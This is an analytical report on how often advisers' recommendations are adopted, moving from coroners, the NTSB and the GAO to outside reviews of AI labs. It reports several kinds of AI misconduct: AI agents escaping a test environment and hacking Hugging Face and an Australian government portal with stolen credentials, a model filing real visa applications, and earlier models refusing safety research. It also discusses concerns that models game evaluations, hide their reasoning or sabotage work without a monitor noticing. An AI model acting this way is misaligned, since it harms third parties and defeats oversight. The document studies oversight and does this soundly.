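An adviser that consults the recipient before publishing can drop unworkable ideas and learn what the recipient has already done. Coroners in Victoria often missed this chance. Only 53 of the 90 organisations said they had been able to give the coroner information during the investigation, and 40 of those felt the coroner had considered their views. On average, the recommendations came almost three years after the death, and by then organisations had often already made the change.

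If the coroners had known about all of those changes and left them out of their recommendations, the implementation rate would have been 60 out of 105, or 57%, instead of 37%, but nobody would have been any safer. Consultation can therefore raise the rate considerably without making recipients do more.

Recipients may also simply agree to what they already wanted to do. In a review of earlier research, Johnsen and colleagues report that officials' existing plans helped to predict whether they made changes after an audit in Norway, but not in Estonia. They also report that Estonian officials found audits useful even though few changes followed. Taro (2016), in *The Attribution Problem in Performance Measurement in the Public Sector*, draws on the survey behind the Estonian findings and argues that people who measure performance too often assume that a result came from the programme they are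 studying.

### Staff and budget

A recipient may agree with a recommendation but have nobody to carry it out. *Factors influencing the implementation of the auditor general’s recommendations* lists shortages of money, time and staff among the reasons South African municipalities leave audit findings unresolved, along with weak monitoring and sometimes poor recommendations. The study relies mainly on official documents and earlier literature, so it can identify these obstacles but not measure how much each one matters.

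Evidence from the US government, however, weakly suggests that staff time is not the main constraint. The consultancy Deloitte used software to analyse more than 40,000 GAO recommendations over 26 years and found that agencies had implemented 81%, according to Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* (2015). Washington Examiner's *Congressional watchdog's recommendations usually followed, Deloitte says* reports that an agency seemed about as likely to implement a recommendation on information systems, for instance, whether it had received 100 of them or 500. If staff time were the main constraint, agencies with 500 should have implemented a smaller share. But those agencies may also be larger and have more people to work on the recommendations.

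### Media attention after a disaster

News coverage can make inaction embarrassing for a minister or chief executive who would otherwise never have heard of the recommendation. Research on government audits has found mixed effects. Johnsen and colleagues cite studies in which media pressure and signals from political leaders helped explain change in Norway and Estonia. Media coverage made no apparent difference in Canada.

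A disaster also changes minds directly, so the effect of the coverage is hard to isolate. Victorian organisations that had acted before the coroner's recommendation cited their own investigation as a prompt in 47% of cases and the death itself in 41%. They cited the coroner's investigation in 20% of cases and the expectation of a recommendation in 10%. The press may have influenced some of these decisions, but many organisations evidently recognised the problem without a journalist or coroner pointing it out.

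### Positive train control before the law

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch in the wrong position. The NTSB dates its campaign for the technology to 1969, when two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. Its first recommendation, issued on 14 October 1970, only asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, to study whether it would be feasible to require some form of automatic control where passenger trains meet other trains. The request was conditional on Congress giving the FRA more authority.

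The FRA did the research and replied in 1972 that the cost and the amount of equipment made such a system impossible for the time being. The NTSB then closed the recommendation as "acceptable action", according to *PTC’s 50th Anniversary?*, a column by Schanoes, a former railway manager. That grade was fair, since the NTSB had asked only for a study. But the recommendation therefore counts as a success in the NTSB's statistics, although the FRA did not require any railway to install anything.

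The NTSB's later requests varied in ambition. In 1971 it asked the FRA to require automatic speed control on all passenger trains. In 1973 it went back to proposing a study, this time to "justify or disprove" the need for automatic control or special procedures on fast commuter lines. In 1990 it put automatic train control on its first list of most wanted safety improvements.

After a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people in 1996, the NTSB asked the FRA in 1997 to require PTC on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the FRA thought the technology too expensive and feared that railways would cut services, pushing passengers into less safe forms of transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs still outweighed the direct safety benefits.

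The FRA had a serious argument. In the ten years to February 2016, 95% of the 7,695 people who died in rail-related incidents were trespassers or were killed at level crossings, where PTC would not have helped. Only 75 were passengers. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), accidents that PTC could have prevented had killed almost 300 people in 50 years. The FRA put the cost of installation at about $14 billion. If PTC prevented another 300 deaths over the next 50 years, installation would cost roughly $47 million per death prevented. This estimate excludes maintenance costs and the benefits of preventing injuries, damage and chemical spills.

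The NTSB's count of preventable accidents also makes its early advice look better than it was. In *Congratulations, NTSB!*, Schanoes points out that civilians could not readily use GPS until the 1990s, so nobody could have installed modern PTC in 1970. But one railway came close before Congress acted. Schanoes recounts that Burlington Northern began developing a system in the late 1980s that worked on parts of its network, then dropped it for reasons unrelated to safety or reliability.

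In 2005 a train ran onto a side track through a switch that someone had left in the wrong position. It hit a parked train and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. The accident helped prompt a 2007 bill that would have required PTC in certain circumstances. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the engineer had missed the signal while texting. The President signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which made PTC compulsory on many lines, on 16 October, 34 days after the crash.

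The NTSB had helped make the case for the law by recording accidents that automatic control could have prevented and arguing for decades that trains needed a safeguard against human error. But the idea was older than the NTSB. Congress had ordered a study of automatic train control in 1906, and in 1922 the regulator at the time had made 49 railways install it on some of their lines. The Chatsworth crash then sped up a bill already before Congress. The NTSB's advice may have made the law more likely or better informed, but 38 years of it had not produced a national PTC requirement.

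A disaster does not always lead to a law so quickly, even when the recommendation already exists. After the 2025 midair collision near Washington, Congress took almost 22 months to reach a partial deal on requiring ADS-B In.

### Positive train control after the law

The 2008 Act gave the railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control. In February 2013 an FRA official could name only four that might be on schedule, including Amtrak and Metrolink, whose train had crashed at Chatsworth. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. Amtrak had not installed automatic train control on that stretch of track.

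After the law required the system, railways still had trouble testing its many parts, getting enough radio spectrum in cities and making their software work with other companies' software. Five months after the Philadelphia crash, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that qualified.

Once PTC was compulsory, advisers could concentrate on whether the railways would finish installing it on time. In 2010 GAO recommended that the FRA tell Congress how likely the railways were to meet the deadline and what could go wrong, and later closed that recommendation as implemented. GAO also asked the FRA for a plan to hold individual railways to account for their progress, and the Department of Transportation agreed. These were small requests to a regulator that already had a legal duty to oversee the work. They probably helped officials foresee delays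 but did not prevent them.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. The law covered 41 railways. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans for the work, equal to almost a quarter of the estimated cost. The finished system still has gaps. Schanoes notes that at some junctions it would only reduce the speed of a collision.

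Two weeks later the NTSB (2021) announced that it would close three PTC recommendations, to CSX, Canadian National and the Chicago commuter railway Metra, as "acceptable action". The CSX recommendation dated back to the Silver Spring collision. The NTSB counts all three as implemented advice, although by then the law required the railways to install PTC.

### How well supported each cause is

Cost and technical difficulty are the best-supported influences on whether recipients follow through. Recipients, regulators and independent researchers all describe their effect, in requests as different as a coroner's safety advice and a parliamentary committee's policy proposals. Legal compulsion is also well supported, mainly because positive train control (PTC) became universal on the required lines only after Congress mandated it. That is a single case, and federal money helped, but it is hard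 to believe that the railways would have spent some $14 billion on the same system by 2020 without the law. The evidence for milder pressure, such as a hearing, is much weaker.

A duty to respond, outside tracking and early consultation all plausibly make recipients more likely to follow through. Surveys offer some support for each, but they cannot rule out that all three are simply more common where recipients are cooperative and advisers are competent. Staff shortages must sometimes prevent action, though nobody has shown how often. Media attention probably helps in some countries, and a disaster can clearly speed up a law, but the evidence does not separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the shock itself.

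None of these studies tested whether specific wording or pressure from insurers makes recipients act more often. Specific wording may well have that effect, and it is worth using anyway because it lets outsiders check the result.

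## Outside advice to AI labs and what became of it

Outside advisers have made dozens of recommendations to AI companies since 2025, but a proper adoption rate is available only for a review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models. OpenAI acted on about half of that review's recommendations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, took part in the review and has also assessed three risk reports by Anthropic. Those assessments record many changes to Anthropic's reports but do not include the number of recommendations Anthropic carried out. Most other advice to AI companies stays private.

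### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so before the release OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might. It trained the model to comply with unsafe requests and to do well at biology and hacking, then checked whether the retrained model reached the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety rules.

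Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method instead. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an older model, and had an hour to question the researchers.

METR (2025) reports that OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out by OpenAI in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models.

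| Recommendations | Who counted | Made | Implemented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advisers | OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| All advisers, high urgency | OpenAI | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| METR only | OpenAI, according to METR | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| METR only | METR | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| METR only, high urgency | METR | 6 | 5 | 83% |

These are cohort rates, but closed-case rates would be about the same because the advice was for tests that OpenAI had to finish before the release. An adoption rate of about half is modest for recommendations that had to be feasible within three weeks. The numbers are small, though, so one recommendation changes METR's rate by six percentage points.

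OpenAI and its adviser METR disagree about one recommendation, probably METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's model card, a technical description of the models, lists the criteria as clarified. METR found that OpenAI had published no such criteria and had described its decision as "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR graded the recommendation as partially addressed.

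METR did not grade especially strictly. It had asked for graphs showing how performance on both biology and hacking tests improves when a model has more computing time or attempts. OpenAI's model card mentions graphs for both, but METR found them for only one test and still counted the recommendation as implemented. Had METR not counted it, the rate would be 41%.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other advisers made only five. But METR labelled six of its own as high urgency, so the others would have had to make six of the 12 high-urgency recommendations. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that several advisers made.

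### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI gave public reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on, all of them high urgency. One adviser wanted it to run every test with a method that gives the model several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything. Another recommendation was to compare refusals by open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in testing.

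The remaining recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA when deciding whether a model was High. ProtocolQA tests how well models find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same warning signal. An institution can't fully adopt all its advisers' recommendations when they contradict one another, and OpenAI could hardly have done so here, because METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA.

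For the other eight, the model card gives no reasons. METR says OpenAI explained its refusals to METR, so some reasons are private. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, but does not mention that only some of those reasons are public.

OpenAI implemented five of METR's six high-urgency recommendations but only three of the other 11. Most of the urgent ones were fairly easy to carry out, such as stating what resources an attacker would have or reporting how often the model refused to answer. They also were not chosen from recommendations that had gone unimplemented, as GAO's priority recommendations are.

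Some of the advice improved the experiment. OpenAI replaced a flawed version of ProtocolQA that had made models look more capable than they were, and reran all the models. It also trained the attacker's model on laboratory procedures with deliberate errors, and added a test based on procedures that had never appeared online. The retrained gpt-oss-120b scored below the expert benchmark on that test, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High. The advice made that conclusion better supported, but neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the advice changed the decision to release the models.

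OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of this before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison concerned the recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI's standard contract terms require assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The NTSB announces when its advice has not been followed, but an adviser bound by such terms would need the company's approval to do the same.

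### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports assess the risk that its AI models could act on their own against human interests and contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting flaws in code. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

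In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft listed 23 objections, six of them significant. The final version lists 12, three of them significant, and some of those are new, so METR dropped at least 11 of the original 23, or 48%. This percentage doesn't measure how often Anthropic adopted METR's recommendations, because Anthropic could meet an objection by rewriting an argument or supplying more information, without changing its models.

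One exchange did uncover a mistake. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training that penalises what a model writes there may teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A count of recommendations would leave out this revision because METR had only asked a question.

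METR also made eight recommendations for future work. Its next full review, five months later, covered a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares those recommendations with what METR wrote in that review.

| METR's recommendation, October 2025 | METR's view, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop harder tests that can put an upper limit on a model's abilities | Evidence "very limited", resting mainly on a survey of 16 employees |
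| Test how well models can tell an evaluation from real use | Still a main concern, recommended again |
| Run experiments on whether models can sabotage work without a monitor noticing | Evidence of hidden reasoning still weak, experiments with extra training recommended |
| Predict a model's performance in advance | Too few predictions that a test could prove wrong |
| Test monitors on models built to misbehave, or on known incidents | Recommended attacking monitoring systems to find their weaknesses |
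| Document incidents more thoroughly and share them | No clear verdict |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning | No clear verdict |
| Explore removing discussions of scheming from training data | No clear verdict |

METR was still asking for more on at least five of the eight subjects. Anthropic may still have worked on them. Opus 4.6 was more capable than the earlier models, so it may have needed stronger evidence. Five months is also a short time for this kind of research.

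Anthropic's second report was weaker than its first in one respect. The 2025 report treated it as a key assumption that Claude was not used on a large scale by other major AI developers, whose safeguards might be looser. Anthropic left this assumption out of the 2026 report, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

### Revisions and promises in 2026

METR sent Anthropic a draft review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped about a third of its open objections (two significant and six minor), leaving six significant and nine minor ones, according to the labels in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

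The objections that disappeared were generally about how Anthropic argued its case. For example, METR had complained that the report considered reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of dangerous goals but largely ignored other stages of training. Answering most of the remaining objections required new evidence. METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 might recognise an artificial test and behave well as a result, which would make good results less reassuring.

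Some of METR's nine recommendations in this review would take Anthropic more work than a rewrite. METR recommended that the company monitor nearly all the work its staff do with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from 10%. It also recommended using several different AI models for important reviews, so that a blind spot in one model would not determine the result.

Anthropic seems to have made progress on at least one of the nine recommendations, METR's advice to test the company's monitoring and review systems by attacking them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a test of its monitoring of reinforcement learning. Three days later, the company corrected the text to clarify that it had attacked only one key component of the system. METR's advice may have prompted the exercise, but Anthropic could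 equally have planned it already.

METR's third review covered the risk that AI might automate research and so speed up the development of harmful technology. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace even an entry-level researcher, largely because none of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in that survey. One was that the lowest option, "Unlikely", was defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

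Five of the 16 employees originally gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that their answers did not mean what they seemed to. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. It then learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question, which made Anthropic's public statement inaccurate. METR also thought that following up with only these five could have biased the results towards lower risk.

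METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without signs of such automation. It recommended finer-grained answer options, more respondents and neutral wording.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed corrections Anthropic had not yet made. The second review leaves out one significant and one minor objection. METR made this clear and told readers to rely on the original review, but anyone who counted objections in the updated one would be treating promised corrections as completed.

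Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR says the company used its control over the text only to have one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review reworded. In future, METR wants to limit that control to redactions. METR saw the full text and called some of Anthropic's redactions reasonable. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, but it is more credible because METR has been willing to call a report's evidence inadequate.

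### Advice from government testers

Governments also test models before release, usually under agreements with the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of these reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in enforcement or training. The institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

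Reporting a weakness implies a recommendation to fix it, so an institute could in principle publish the share of its reported weaknesses that were fixed. OpenAI did not say exactly how many British reports there were or how many it had fully dealt with. It fixed both of the weaknesses in the American findings, but two cases are too few to show how the company generally responds.

It can also be unclear whether a test prompted a later improvement. The UK institute had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less often. METR asked why and was satisfied with the answer, but Anthropic gave it privately.

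### Standing councils

OpenAI consults an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of doctors on mental health and users' well-being. It does not appear to publish a list of either group's recommendations with its replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it follows their advice.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has published more, but it consists of members of the company's own board. In 2024 it recommended changes in five areas, including security and openness about safety work, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. That is an acceptance rate of 100%, but the recommendations were broad. The committee can also delay a model's release, so its role is not only advisory.

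In March 2019, Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider the ethics of AI. One soon withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, the conservative Heritage Foundation's president Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it could advise on anything.

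Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had a more productive ethics board for a time. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project amid a public outcry. Counting only those two pieces of advice, Axon's acceptance rate would be 50%, which doesn't reflect how quickly the company overrode its advisers in a crisis.

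Meta's Oversight Board has also offered to advise AI companies. No other AI developer appears to have publicly accepted, so the offer has produced no recommendations to count. A company that accepted would have to decide whether to commit, as Meta has, to responding to the Board's recommendations.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back twice to look at more data and run more experiments. METR published a detailed report in late August.

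On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no further details.

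The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

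OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The two accounts are not entirely incompatible, because a researcher could have had a duty to speak to METR and still have shared something that the company's rules forbade. Without knowing what the researchers shared, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too frank.

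In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. Agreement to both requests would count as success in an acceptance rate, but METR's work inside a company also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. To check Anthropic's written answers in 2025, METR managed to interview only one employee before it published. If staff at AI companies come to see such conversations as a risk to their jobs, outside advisers will have to rely even more on what management tells them.

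## Whether advisory oversight would work for AI labs

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build advanced AI models, and Nvidia makes the chips that run most of them. On 3 December company leaders and the administration set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but the accord is non-binding. The case for expecting such arrangements to work rests on four premises:

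1. Advisers elsewhere see most of their recommendations adopted.
2. The advice causes much of that adoption.
3. The conditions that produce adoption exist at AI labs, or someone could create them.
4. The recommendations that labs adopt would include those that matter most for preventing severe harm.

If all four are true, advisory oversight would constrain AI labs usefully.

### How much recipients adopt

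The records of American auditors and accident investigators support the claim that recipients adopt most recommendations. Agencies implement 77% of the GAO's recommendations within five years, and recipients have implemented roughly 68% of all those the NTSB has issued. But British governments implemented only about 40% of select committees' recommendations, and Meta's Oversight Board had evidence that Meta fully implemented 19% of the board's recommendations.

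A forecast for AI labs should probably start nearer to 50% than to 80%, because the closest precedents are Meta and OpenAI, two technology companies that invited the advice they received. OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations about its gpt-oss models, even though it had limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. The low figures may partly reflect newer recommendations, stricter standards of proof or more ambitious requests, and adjusting for these would raise Meta's rate considerably.

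### How much the advice causes

Recipients often have other reasons for doing what an adviser recommends. In Victoria, for example, organisations had already taken the action a coroner recommended almost as often as they took it in response to the recommendation.

The same doubt applies to AI labs. METR recommended that Anthropic attack its own monitoring, but Anthropic may already have planned to do so. Outsiders can also find mistakes that a company doesn't know it has made. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude's written reasoning only after METR asked for details, and no prior plan explains that correction.

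Advice seems most likely to change what a recipient does when the recipient lacks knowledge. It does much less when the recipient understands the problem but objects to the cost of fixing it, as the railways did with automatic train control. AI safety is a young field, and labs may have more undiscovered mistakes than a railway does, which is a reason to expect advice to help. It would probably do less to get labs to adopt the most expensive safeguards.

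### Whether AI labs offer the right conditions

The table compares five conditions that affect whether an adviser can do its job and whether the recipient follows through.

| Condition | NTSB and GAO | Outside advisers to AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Legal powers to obtain records | Mostly what the company agrees to show |
| Funding | Congress | Varies, but under the accord the company hires its auditor |
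| Regulator behind the adviser | Agencies such as the FAA can turn NTSB advice into rules, and Congress can act on GAO's | The European Commission in the EU, and no settled equivalent in the US |
| Competitive pressure | Weak for agencies, and a rule binds rival airlines alike | A lab that acts alone bears the cost alone |
| Speed | 90 days to answer the NTSB, five years in GAO's rate | A new model every few months |

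AI companies let non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research examine some of their systems, but the companies control the scope, terms and timing (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). Advisers also can't investigate incidents they haven't been told about. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

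Some companies do volunteer such information. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had found a real visa application form on a State Department website after a practice copy failed to load, and had filed 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But even a legal right to information is of little use if the company has kept no record. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

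An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Congress could create a similar board for AI auditors or pay the auditors through a levy on the industry. Public funding has its own risks, since publicly funded inspectors general have been dismissed and had their staff cut.

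Competition is harder to deal with. If an adviser recommends a month of extra tests before a release, a lab that agrees could lose customers to rivals that don't, even if everyone would be safer if they all waited. An adviser can reduce the problem by sending the same recommendation to every lab, and the accord gives its six signatories a common deadline. Labs also have some interest in duties that their rivals share. OpenAI supports the part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, that would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But even when every lab receives the same recommendation, one can still ignore it, and the others may then do the same.

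### Five years and two months

GAO's five-year window is far too long for AI. Anthropic announced or released three models about two months apart: Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations on 7 April, and Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. At that pace, a company would release some 30 models in five years. In May, METR published its review of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, but Anthropic had already announced a more capable model by then.

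This comparison overstates how slow advice has to be. Much of METR's advice concerned how Anthropic tests and monitors its models in general, so it remained useful after Opus 4.6. Recipients can also act within days, as the FAA did on open-door flights and OpenAI did on the flaws that US government testers found.

However, those requests were narrow. Five months after asking Anthropic for harder tests of its models' abilities, METR still found the evidence very limited. If a safeguard takes a year to develop and a company releases a new model every two months, the company must either delay releases or release models without the safeguard. The deadline for having safeguards ready is strictest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

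### Whether labs would adopt what matters most

Even a high adoption rate can leave a serious gap. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe requires all of ten safeguards, and that a lab has an 80% chance of adopting each one. If the decisions are independent, its chance of adopting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have an 80% chance of adopting all ten, the lab would need about a 98% chance of adopting each.

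Decisions at one company are unlikely to be independent of one another, because the same executives make many of them under the same budget and competition. The average adoption rate is 80% in every row of the table below, but the chance of adopting all ten safeguards varies widely.

| How the lab decides | Chance that it adopts all ten |
|---|---|
| Each decision is independent, with probability 0.8 | 11% |
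| The lab is equally likely to be cooperative (0.95 for each safeguard) or reluctant (0.65) | 31% |
| It adopts everything 80% of the time and nothing otherwise | 80% |
| It can afford exactly eight and always leaves out two | 0% |

Positive correlation helps because the successes occur in the same labs. A fixed budget has the opposite effect because each safeguard a lab pays for leaves less money for others. Nobody has enough data to say which row describes a real AI lab.

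It is also strict to assume that all ten are necessary, because one safeguard can often make up for the failure of another. If a model slips past a monitor, for example, a secure test environment may still contain it. If any eight of the ten were enough, independent decisions would give a 68% chance of success. If any one were enough, the chance of failure would be only about one in ten million. But correlated decisions would then be dangerous, because a lab that adopts either everything or nothing has a 20% chance of adopting nothing.

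Some safeguards are also more likely to be adopted than others. Suppose nine easy ones each have a probability of 0.85 and a demanding one has 0.35. The average is still 80%, but the lab will probably go without the demanding one, even if it matters most. Evidence from elsewhere makes this plausible. Select committees' recommendations for significant change succeeded less often than those for small changes, and Meta was still assessing some of the Board's main objections more than a year after the Board made them.

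However, OpenAI carried out nearly all of METR's urgent recommendations, although most of them were fairly easy. In the outside reviews described earlier, no reviewer asked OpenAI or Anthropic to cancel or postpone a release, so the results are little evidence of how a lab would respond to that request, the most demanding an adviser could make. For severe harm, the optimistic argument depends heavily on how labs would respond to it.

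### What the law requires now

California, New York and the EU each regulate the largest AI developers, but none requires a company to respond to or follow an outside evaluator's recommendations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and send a state agency summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a further requirement to disclose the role of outside evaluators, "if any", so a developer can comply without using one. An earlier bill would have required annual independent audits, with penalties for repeat violations of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 has no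 audit requirement and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance, but the final version requires them only to report how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's new oversight office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's expert advisers had recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE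 Act)* notes, but neither state adopted that recommendation.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Either exception could apply to many models if developers release them faster than evaluators can assess them.

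Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An evaluator's advice in Europe is not binding, but the Commission can use these powers to act on it.

The Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of these laws. Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

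### An accident investigation board for AI

Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a body much like the NTSB, with the same rules for appointing its five members and a similar power to subpoena witnesses. The board would employ engineers and forensic experts but would not assign legal fault. Johnson reports that it would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, and gaps in federal regulation. In November, a bipartisan group proposed its own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

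Such a board would largely solve the problems of access and funding. Its members could compel evidence about the Australian breach, for example, without waiting for OpenAI to choose what to send and when. But Markey's bill is about hacking, so it might not cover a lab whose model gave poor answers in a safety test or helped someone design a weapon.

Investigators also learn from events that have already happened, and a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first. Including near misses reduces this weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm as an incident, even if it caused none. AI agents produced several such events in the summer of 2026, so a board would have had cases to investigate, but it could not have made a lab act on its findings.

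### A duty to answer, and someone to grade the answers

Congress could require AI labs to answer an investigator's recommendations, as the Secretary of Transportation must. The FAA's answers after the Washington collision suggest that labs might still resist some recommendations. The NTSB found a third of those answers unacceptable, according to Shepardson, but families and senators could still use them.

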